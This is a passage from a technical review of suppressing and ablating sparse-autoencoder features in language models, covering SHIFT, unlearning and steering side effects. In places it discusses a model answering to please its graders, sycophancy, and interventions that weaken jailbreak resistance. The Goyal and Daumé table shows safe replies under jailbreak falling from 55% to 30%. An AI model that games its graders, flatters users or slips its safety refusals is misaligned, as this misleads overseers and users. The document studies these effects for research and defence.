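A specificity near 1 means the ablation moved the target about as much as it moved the other outputs on average. The ratio depends on which other outputs are included in that average. If an ablation lowers the target by 1, moves one of 100 other outputs by 1, and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the specificity is 100, even though the side effect is as large as the intended effect.

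Bal first used a toy network with known concept directions, which stored 22 concepts in eight dimensions. He matched each concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign, then ablated that feature on inputs containing only that concept. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 matches had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and the median specificity was 169. But ablating two of the 22 features, which Bal calls causally inert, did nothing because they never fired when their concept was present.

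In a rerun of the experiment, the two inert matches had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy network stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. Because SAE features can't have negative activations, each of these features fired for only one concept in its pair. Pushing the activation vector backwards along one such feature's direction still raised the other concept's output 310 times as much as it changed the remaining outputs. A feature's direction can therefore steer the network towards a concept that the feature doesn't detect.

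Bal's summary of the audit incorrectly puts inert features at up to 77% of those that passed the 0.90 bar in a poorly trained SAE. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, whether or not they passed, and only about one match in nine passed in SAEs trained with that setting. In the rerun, three of the 18 matches that passed were inert (17%).

Evidence from real language models is limited. Bal tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those never fired. The median specificity of the seven was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so closeness of direction was a poor guide to meaning.

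A feature that doesn't fire gets an attribution score of zero against a zero baseline, so it can't appear at the top of a list ranked by attribution. But a feature chosen by its direction or label may not fire on the relevant prompts. Suppressing it would then change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't matter. Checking first that the feature fires on those prompts takes little effort.

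### Selectivity in a study of grammar

A feature that represents a concept should affect the model's output on inputs where the concept is present, but not on similar inputs where it is absent. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, turned this into three conditions that a set of features must meet together. Using BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ by one word, they picked the SAE features that fired more on the ungrammatical sentences, zeroed them, and measured the change in each sentence's log-probability.

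- Ungrammatical sentences should become more likely, and by more than after zeroing an equal number of random features.
- Grammatical sentences should change by less than 0.05 on average, and no differently than with random features.
- Ungrammatical sentences should gain more than grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

In each of six models, the first condition held for 6 to 13 of the 13 grammatical phenomena. All three conditions held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features apparently affected how likely sentences were in general.

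The negative result is weaker than it looks from the count. Irregular word forms failed the second condition even though grammatical sentences changed by only 0.016, because random features changed them by 0.029. The third condition has a more serious problem. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after ablation without subtracting their difference before ablation, so the result depends on which sentence the model already preferred.

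For agreement between determiners and nouns, ungrammatical sentences gained 0.19 and grammatical ones 0.05, yet the third condition failed. For island effects, ungrammatical sentences lost more than grammatical ones, and the third condition passed. The conditions as worded are still a good template if the calculation uses changes from the original model. The controls should also be as active as the tested features, which Hardy and Padó's controls were not.

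### Repeating the measurement

The next check for an SAE feature is to train a second SAE with a different random seed, or find another public one for the same layer, and look for a feature with a similar direction. One then tests whether that feature fires on the same passages and has the same effect. The most important features in some SAEs have no match in a second one, and Bal's counts for his poorly trained SAE changed greatly between two runs of the same design. A neuron has no dictionary to retrain, but one can examine what it fires on in a different collection of text.

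Tests should also vary the prompt's wording. When Munigety rephrased his prompts, the name features fired much as before but had considerably weaker effects on the answer. A test that recorded only activations would not have detected this weakening. In the decimals case, Sandoval found that the prompt format can determine whether the error occurs at all.

### A proposed experiment on the decimals

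The proposed design below would test the "Bible verses" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It keeps the original intervention, which zeroes 500 neurons chosen by label, and measures five things.

| Score | Example | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals, shorter number larger | 9.8 and 9.11 | Which is bigger? | 9.8 |
| Decimals, longer number larger | 9.1 and 9.11 | Which is bigger? | 9.11 |
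| Verse order | 9:8 and 9:11 | Which verse comes later? | 9:11 |
| Version order | 9.8 and 9.11 | Which release is newer? | 9.11 |
| Addition | 9.8 and 9.11 | What is the sum? | 18.91 |

Each comparison also has a reversed version that asks for the smaller number, the earlier verse or the older release. A preference for shorter numbers would raise accuracy on one wording and lower it on the other, so its effect would cancel out. Every question appears with the numbers in both orders and in both of Sandoval's main formats.

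With 1,000 different pairs of numbers in each set, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so an effect half the size of the original 21 points would be easy to see. A score near 100% can't rise much, so the experiment should also record the difference in log-probability between the two answers.

The experimenters match each of the 500 neurons with a control neuron in the same layer that has output weights of similar length and a label unrelated to scripture or numbers. On the decimals questions, the control neuron's activation should have the same sign as the original's and a similar size. They draw 100 such control sets, discarding any whose combined vector is much longer or shorter than that of the Bible neurons. The probability that the Bible neurons would have a larger effect than all 100 sets by chance is about 1%.

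Half the number pairs are for settling the details, and the other half are for the final measurement. Guo and colleagues split their prompts similarly, choosing features on 7,063 and measuring effects on 1,755 others. They found that features selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on the held-out prompts than features selected by correlation. A second test set of the neurons with the highest attribution scores would therefore be useful.

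Before the final measurement, the experimenters should write down the change they expect in each score, averaged over the two wordings and compared with the matched controls. Munigety registered his hypotheses in advance, but one of them allowed a feature to be necessary, to contribute, or to have no effect, so no result could have contradicted it.

| Reading | 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.1 and 9.11 | Verse order | Version order | Addition |
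|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neurons supply verse order, and the label is right | Rises | Falls or stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| They order any two numbers with a separator, and the label is too narrow | Rises | Falls or stays | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| They respond to scripture and also help handle numbers in general | Rises | Uncertain | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| They add noise to the comparison | Rises | Rises | Stays or rises | Stays or rises | Stays or rises |
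| Suppression only favours shorter numbers | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Any equally large disturbance has the same effect | Same as controls | Same as controls | Same as controls | Same as controls | Same as controls |

Comparing 9.1 with 9.11 can show whether a feature contributes verse order or noise. Verse order and decimal order both put 9.11 after 9.1, so removing a source of verse order can't improve the answer, but removing noise can. A test with version numbers then shows how broadly the ordering applies.

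A lower score on verse order could also mean that the model no longer understands questions about verses. Asking it which chapter contains verse 9:11 would check this, because the answer requires no ordering. For addition, recording which digits are wrong would help identify the cause of a lower score. When Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. More errors of that kind after suppression would suggest that the model handles digits less well, while wildly wrong sums would suggest a more general disruption.

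The 500 neurons may not all do the same thing. If the scores fit none of the rows, or partly fit two, the next step would be to group the neurons by their activations on the minimal pairs and suppress each group separately.

### Whether the concept ought to matter

Even if the experiment clearly showed that the neurons order verses and decimals but not versions, they could still respond to something that none of the questions includes, such as section numbers in a contract.

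The experiment also can't show whether verse order *should* affect the answer. The right answer to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" is 9.8 in arithmetic but 9.11 in a conversation about software releases. Neurons that push the model towards 9.11 would have the same measured effect in both conversations, so judging whether their influence is an error requires knowing what the question means.

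## Removing features judged irrelevant

Suppression changes the model so that a feature can no longer influence its answers, which goes further than the tests above. The best-known method for removing features that seem irrelevant is SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It comes from the ICLR 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues that also presented the grammar circuits described earlier.

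### How SHIFT works

SHIFT is for classifiers trained on data in which an unintended cue predicts the right answer as well as the intended one does. Training on such data doesn't favor the intended cue, and the classifier's accuracy on that data can't show which cue it uses.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies that also records each person's gender. They used only the biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The method has five steps.

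1. Train a classifier on the biased data. Here this meant averaging a language model's activations over each biography and fitting a linear classifier to the averages, without changing the language model.
2. Rank the SAE features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy, using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and keep those above a threshold.
3. Have a person decide whether each remaining feature is relevant to the task.
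4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model.

The judges saw the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens it most affects. They removed, for example, a feature that fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", but kept one that fires on "RN" and "nurse". In total, they removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B.

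Marks and colleagues kept some of Gemma's features because these were too hard to interpret. Such features can have large effects, but they fire mainly on the special token that starts the input, and the tokens they promote are uninformative.

### Results on professions and gender

The final test used equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender columns below show how often the classifier's answer matched the one that gender alone would suggest, which would be 50% of the time for a classifier that ignored gender. The worst-group columns give the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

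| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
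| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Keyword method | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Because the four groups are the same size, simple arithmetic separates the people who fit the training pattern from those who don't. If P is the profession score and G the gender score, both in per cent, then

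accuracy on male professors and female nurses = P + G − 50

accuracy on male nurses and female professors = P − G + 50

For Pythia, the original classifier was right for 99.3% of people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of those who didn't. Removing the 55 features lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%. In Gemma, accuracy on people who fit the pattern fell from 99.6% to 77.5%. The removal had taken away much of the information the classifier needed to recognise professions, as well as information about gender.

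Retraining the classifier repaired this damage without bringing the bias back, even though the training data was as biased as before. This probably worked because the language model stayed fixed and the gender features stayed at zero, so the new classifier could use only the information that remained.

Selecting features by human judgement worked about as well as selecting them with gender labels from the balanced data. For Pythia, it gave the same profession accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy, while for Gemma it did somewhat worse. Removing random features had no effect, but this is a weak control, because Marks and colleagues matched only the number of features removed, and many of the random ones may hardly have fired on the biographies.

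Marks and colleagues abandoned their attempt to apply SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, seemed to fire at the start and end of sentences, but also on any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. Even choosing neurons with the help of gender labels worked poorly, apparently because the neurons that matter most for gender also help identify the profession. The comparison with SAE features isn't perfectly even, since the researchers set neurons to their average values and SAE features to zero.

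The keyword method in the table, concept bottleneck probing, needs no SAE. It describes each biography by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. On Gemma, it easily beat the version of SHIFT without retraining, but not the version with retraining.

### The word-level critique

A critique published in 2025 argued that this test was too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia came from the SAE on the token embeddings, which represent individual tokens before any layer has processed them. An embedding contains no information about the surrounding text, so a gender feature there can respond only to tokens such as "she". Removing only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%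 and 58.5%.

The critics then tried a method without SAEs. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia's layer 1 activations. It reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. The same deletion gave only 86.5% at layer 4, the layer SHIFT's classifier used. With another model, a classifier trained on the embeddings alone after the same deletion reached 92.7%.

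These results show that success on these biographies is weak evidence for SHIFT, since a tool that only detected particular words could do almost as well. The critics stressed that the results don't show that SHIFT is a bad method.

One of the SHIFT researchers replied that its value lies in cases where no data separates the intended cue from the unintended one. Suppose people grade a model's answers. A model that gives the answer it believes is correct will get the same grades as one that gives the answer its graders believe is correct, whenever the two answers agree. When they differ, the graders are wrong and can't supply the right label. Deleting words wouldn't help either, because the difference isn't tied to particular words. But if some features represent what the graders believe, a person could recognise and remove them.

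The researcher also conceded that the word-deletion result made success on harder tasks seem less likely. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting separating data as they would into interpretability.

The biography experiment doesn't show that SHIFT can do what the reply describes, though the reply is persuasive about why such a method would be useful. Deleting pronouns also doesn't require examples of male nurses or female professors, so SHIFT had no advantage on this task in the data it needed. The case for SHIFT depends on tests with concepts that can't be identified with a list of words.

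### Automated relevance judgements

Judging dozens of features by hand is slow, and two people might disagree. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person. For each feature, the model received five passages that strongly activated it and five tokens it promoted, then rated the feature's connection with each concept from 0 to 4.

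Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with 60 ratings made by hand. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both judges called half the features related to a concept, these values would correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of features. Agreement may be lower on new features, because Karvonen and colleagues used the same examples to improve their instructions to Claude.

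Claude's usual mistake was to rate a feature 0 when it had some connection with the concept. In SHIFT, this mistake would lead to removing a feature that helps identify the profession. The researchers therefore counted even a rating of 1 as a connection.

They used the method to compare SAEs, scoring each one by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

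The original SHIFT result for Pythia, before retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. That experiment used 16 SAEs throughout the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single, better SAE, of the TopK type at layer 4, raised profession accuracy to 90%.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, making gender the intended answer and removing the profession features, because their biased classifiers for Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession rather than gender. For professors and nurses, the best result raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. The same feature for nursing words is therefore relevant in one version of the task and spurious in the other.

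A quicker version of the test skips the judge and selects the features that most influence a second classifier, which is trained to detect the unwanted concept. Across SAEs, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with scores based on Claude's judgements. The quicker version works well for comparing SAEs, but it needs labels for the unwanted concept, which SHIFT was designed to do without. A good score therefore shows that an SAE separates two known concepts, but it doesn't show that a person could have found the unwanted one by reading the SAE's features.

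SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this test called spurious correlation removal. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it to show that a new training method separates concepts better in a small Pythia model.

Other work has improved parts of the procedure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs in the original Pythia experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy before retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%, which suggests that the general SAEs had missed some of the features that mattered. After retraining, the difference was half a point. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the biography test to Gemma-2-9B and selects features by fitting a sparse linear classifier to their activations. This method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

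The best way to choose which features to remove may depend on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025) removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes. Choosing features by attribution score worked for stereotypes about race, gender and professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT removes features after a classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept while the language model itself is learning. If v is the concept's direction, with length one, then each activation vector x becomes

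x − (x · v)v

throughout fine-tuning. Training can't then reduce the model's errors by using the component along v, so it has less reason to strengthen the model's dependence on that concept. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the ablation. The 2025 critique counted this among the promising follow-ups to SHIFT, though it described the settings tested so far as fairly artificial.

Training the whole model can lead earlier layers to encode the concept in another way, a risk that SHIFT avoids. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) examined this problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* by training a vision model to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training set appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the background was as good a cue as the bird.

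One of several erasure methods tested, LEACE, makes the average activations for the two backgrounds equal. When it was applied at a middle layer during training, a linear probe retrained on that layer could barely detect the background. But the model had kept the information in a form that LEACE didn't remove, so a nonlinear probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, and two layers later linear probes could too.

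Fel and colleagues instead allow the model to represent the background but penalise it for using the background in its answer. Their simplest penalty resembles an attribution score:

training loss = task loss + λ × average of (∂s/∂v)²

Here s is the classifier's output, ∂s/∂v is the rate at which s changes along the background direction v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the whole model could change, similar penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers had to keep updating v during training, because with a fixed direction the model moved the background information elsewhere. With the vision model frozen, simple ablation was also nearly as accurate as training on balanced data. SHIFT's retraining step benefits from a similar restriction, since only the linear classifier can change.

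In the training images, each kind of bird always appeared on the same background, but the researchers found v using 64 other birds, each pictured on both backgrounds. So they had data that isolated the unwanted concept, even though they didn't use labels for the kind of bird.

They also studied a harder concept, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with users whether or not the users are right. A similar penalty reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the preference data used for training, and preserved the models' general abilities. This is much closer to the cases that the defence of SHIFT is about. It is evidence for controlling a model's reliance on a known concept, but not for having a person inspect features and discard the strange ones.

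### Formatting bias in reward models

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Many reward models favour answers with formatting such as headings and bold text, even when the content is wrong. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by suppressing SAE features in six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

They began with 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one formatted and one not. For each SAE feature, they measured the average difference in activation between the two versions and how much that difference varied. They chose the ten features that best combined a large difference with low variation, then set them to zero while the reward model scored answers.

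These are the averages over the six models on RM-Bench, a test in which the reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: the incorrect answer has better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Removing the ten features lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons, where the bias had been helping, and raised it on the hard ones, as expected. Accuracy with equal formatting barely moved. If style had stopped mattering, the easy and hard scores should be about the same, but the gap between them fell only from 42 points to 30, so most of the preference remained. Features outside the ten may carry some of it, and some of it may concern other aspects of style, such as length.

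Some of the change could also come from the SAE's reconstruction error, because the baseline apparently used the model's original activations and the intervention did not.

Sun and colleagues didn't need labels to choose the features, which helped in at least one case. A feature in layer 3 fires on the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text, but GPT-4o mini labelled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Someone looking for formatting features by label would probably have missed it, and someone looking for features relevant to answer quality might even have kept it.

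The features chosen for removal in one reward model, Skywork, were less suitable for another, Tulu. Removing them from Tulu raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy with equal formatting from 73.8% to 63.4%, apparently because Tulu had been using some of them to judge content. The two models share a base model, so even a correct description of what triggers a feature isn't enough to show that removing it is safe.

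### How much depends on the judgement

The features judged in the biography task were unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of Pythia features from 0 to 100. The 30 SAE features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Judging a feature's relevance is much easier when it clearly responds to "she" than when its label is vague.

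When a judge is unsure whether a feature is relevant, removing it tends to be safer than keeping it, provided that the model has other ways to do the task. If the feature was a useful one about profession, retraining can often compensate by relying on other profession features. But retraining may make matters worse if the judge leaves a gender feature in place, because gender still predicts every answer in the biased data.

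People can misjudge a feature's relevance when many tasks share it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has an addition feature that also fires on journal citations. Someone who saw mainly the citations would remove it from an arithmetic task as irrelevant, and retraining a linear classifier on the final activations might not restore the missing addition step.

The unwanted concept must also be clearly irrelevant to the task. Almost everyone would agree that a classifier shouldn't use gender to decide whether a biography describes a nurse. Formatting is less clear-cut, because headings and lists can make a correct answer easier to use. A reward model that ignored them completely might be worse, and better feature labels wouldn't settle how much formatting should count.

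"Bible verses" easily passes this test, since scripture has no bearing on which of two decimals is larger, but the label itself is in doubt. Transluce chose the 500 neurons it silenced by searching their labels, without a person checking the passages and effects of each one, and SHIFT's judges gave up on neurons.

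## What suppression damages and when it is justified

Suppressing a feature affects every computation that uses it, including ones nobody considered when choosing the feature. Changes to behaviour that the suppression was not meant to alter are called off-target effects. In published tests, these effects range from almost none to the model no longer replying.

### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

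An early systematic test of steering is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers took 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, varying the multiple from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about nine kinds of social bias.

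Steering any of the 29 features at a strength between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general ability. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

Off-target effects appeared even within the safe range. Moving a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. On political questions, a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The researchers sampled just ten answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

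Some of this may come from the steering method, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction at every token, whether or not the feature fires there. Setting the feature to zero would have no effect on text where it doesn't fire. The gender feature doesn't necessarily fire on questions about age, so zeroing it might have left many of those answers unchanged.

### Unlearning with SAE features

Unlearning means making a model lose particular knowledge while it keeps the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. One SAE feature in a small Gemma model fired on text about natural selection and adaptation. It also fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with probability above 0.99.

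Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. The model switched to a wrong answer only when the researchers held the feature at about −20, although its highest natural activation on the WMDP text was 10.9. This injected a large vector in the opposite direction that would never occur in normal use, rather than simply removing the feature.

Suppressing 10 to 50 features in Gemma-2-2B removed about as many correct answers as RMU did, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Suppression reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but apparently did less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text.

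*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has lost specific knowledge or is broken more generally. It audits models that generate text by diffusion, refining many tokens together. Suppressing selected features lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppressing random SAE features gave 30.2%, and a control based on Gaussian noise gave 32.4%. Suppressing the selected features also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.85 points more than the noise did.

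The model's written replies cast doubt on whether the effect is targeted and the damage moderate. It returned nothing for 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts, and for 90 with the noise control. A low multiple-choice score from such a model is weak evidence of what it still knows.

### Ablating one task's features and testing the others

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested off-target effects more directly in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma-2-2B state facts about countries, translate words, and transform verbs, for instance into the past tense or capitals. The model answered every question correctly before any intervention.

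To find features that work together, Deng and colleagues then put two features from neighbouring layers in the same group if their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They kept the groups whose ablation changed the output most, and matched each one to a concept such as "China" or a relation such as "capital city". Finally, they ablated the groups for one task and measured accuracy on all three tasks. On the task whose groups they had ablated, they left out the question those groups came from.

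| Features ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the country and translation features had mostly specific effects, and any other damage was to related material. But removing the verb features made the model lose more than a quarter of its answers about countries, which have no obvious connection with verbs.

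One explanation is that these features help with something all three tasks need, such as following the pattern set by the examples in the prompt. Another is that Deng and colleagues removed more of the model's activity in this case, since they often combined several groups to represent one verb or transformation. Suppressing equally large and active sets of unrelated features for comparison would help decide between these explanations.

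Even the good results probably make suppression look safer than it is. Before forming the groups, Deng and colleagues discarded every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens. In preliminary experiments, ablating those denser features made the model's text incoherent. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that many dense features have general functions, such as tracking position. Someone who chooses which features to suppress by their labels could suppress these dense features too.

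### Damage from a combination of features

Suppressing features one at a time can also miss damage that appears when they are suppressed together. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied three features in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", none of which sounds necessary for a soup recipe. Subtracting a fixed amount of the philosophy direction left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Subtracting the same amount of all three sometimes made the model write a recipe with the right layout but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

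This comparison isn't quite fair, because three nearly perpendicular directions add up to a vector 1.9 times as long as one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore ran several controls of similar total size.

| Directions subtracted | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 6 of 2,400 |
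| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The placeholder codes do seem specific to these three features. But subtracting the other sets of three also damaged the text. Between 8% and 54% of their outputs failed a standard check for broken text, compared with 4% for the original three. The intervention was also drastic, since at every token it subtracted a vector about 60% as long as the average activation vector. Zeroing the three features would usually be much milder, so the result doesn't estimate the damage from ordinary suppression, though it is a reason to test features together.

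### Why damage goes unseen

The simplest reason damage goes unnoticed is that nobody checks for it. The Transluce experiment reported only accuracy on decimals. Adding a general benchmark such as MMLU helps, but it can miss damage to behaviour closely related to the target.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give a clear example. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One method tries to correct this by removing a direction associated with false refusals, after making that direction perpendicular to the one for justified refusals. These are the results that Goyal and Daumé report for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

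| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 84% | 93% |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% | 54% |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt | 55% | 30% |

Safety under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals, fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Someone who checked only the first three rows would probably call the intervention a success. The directions came from labelled examples rather than an SAE, but the problem doesn't seem to depend on how one finds the direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls this kind of link between safety behaviours entanglement.

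Automatic checks of the text, which usually look for very short outputs and repeated words, can miss damage too. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together, such a check found no broken outputs, yet the variety of words had fallen to 35% of normal and every output repeated itself or used very few different words. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, and that this did not show in the aggregate scores.

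A feature's rare functions are hard to find by testing. Suppose suppression spoils one answer in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts will contain no spoiled answers about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, but a service that answers a million questions a day would give about 100 spoiled answers. More generally, if n random prompts show no damage, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

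The effect of removing a feature also varies with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues had enough data to analyse 10,632 features involved in facts about countries, across three SAEs. Removal changed the output in a consistent direction for only 25 of them. A few test prompts therefore don't reliably show what a suppressed feature would have done on other prompts. In one of the SAEs, the reported overlap implies that eight of the 14 features selected for the Word Content task were also selected for translation, so testing only one task could easily miss damage to the other.

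Some damage is easier to anticipate. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that unlearning a topic does the most harm to material that the model represents similarly. For a feature labelled "Bible verses", the first things to check would be dates, section numbers, version numbers and questions about scripture.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tries to predict which features have side effects before steering with them. Duan measured 300 features in each of four models and fitted a predictor to simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours'. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to have fewer side effects disturbed 26% fewer later features, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to have more. In Gemma-2-2B the difference was only 4%, and the most useful statistic varied between models. The method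 could help researchers choose between candidate features, but they would first have to measure many interventions in the model.

### The argument for suppression

The case for suppressing a feature that seems irrelevant depends on four premises:

- The label is right across the feature's range.
- The concept in the label ought not to influence this output.
- The feature does nothing else that is needed where people will use the model.
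- Removing the feature removes the influence.

If all four are true, suppression should remove an unwanted influence without damaging anything else. Each can be false independently of the others, and they need different kinds of evidence.

**The label is right across the feature's range.** People judge relevance from the label, so a wrong label can lead them to remove a feature the task needs, such as the addition feature that also fires on journal citations. Deng and colleagues found that no feature group from prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, while some translation features had descriptions about programming.

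A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but omit much of the feature's effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a Gemma feature whose label mentions an AI model's disclaimers about itself. Suppressing it reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. It also increased the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text otherwise remained as varied as before.

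Good evidence for this premise would be a label that predicts the feature's activation on new passages, whether that activation is weak or strong, including on text like that in the intended use. The label should also predict what changes when someone sets the activation to a different value.

**The concept ought not to influence this output.** Deciding this requires a statement, written before looking at the features, of what the right answer may depend on, because measurements can't settle the question. One can then check the statement with pairs of inputs in which only the concept changes. If competent people would give the same answer to both inputs, the concept shouldn't matter.

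The premise also applies only to "this output". Verse order shouldn't affect a comparison of decimals, but it should affect a question about which verse comes later, and permanently zeroing the verse-order feature removes it from both.

**The feature does nothing else that is needed.** Testing can refute this premise but can't fully establish it, because the tests may have missed a needed function. The best available evidence combines tests on a representative sample of real use, tests on neighbouring tasks and unusual prompts, and an account of how the feature affects later layers. The representative sample puts an upper limit on how common damage can be, and the other two help find damage that is rare but serious.

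Whether suppressing a feature is justified depends heavily on where people will use the model. If a gender feature is also necessary for pronouns, that matters in a chatbot but not in a model that only sorts biographies by profession.

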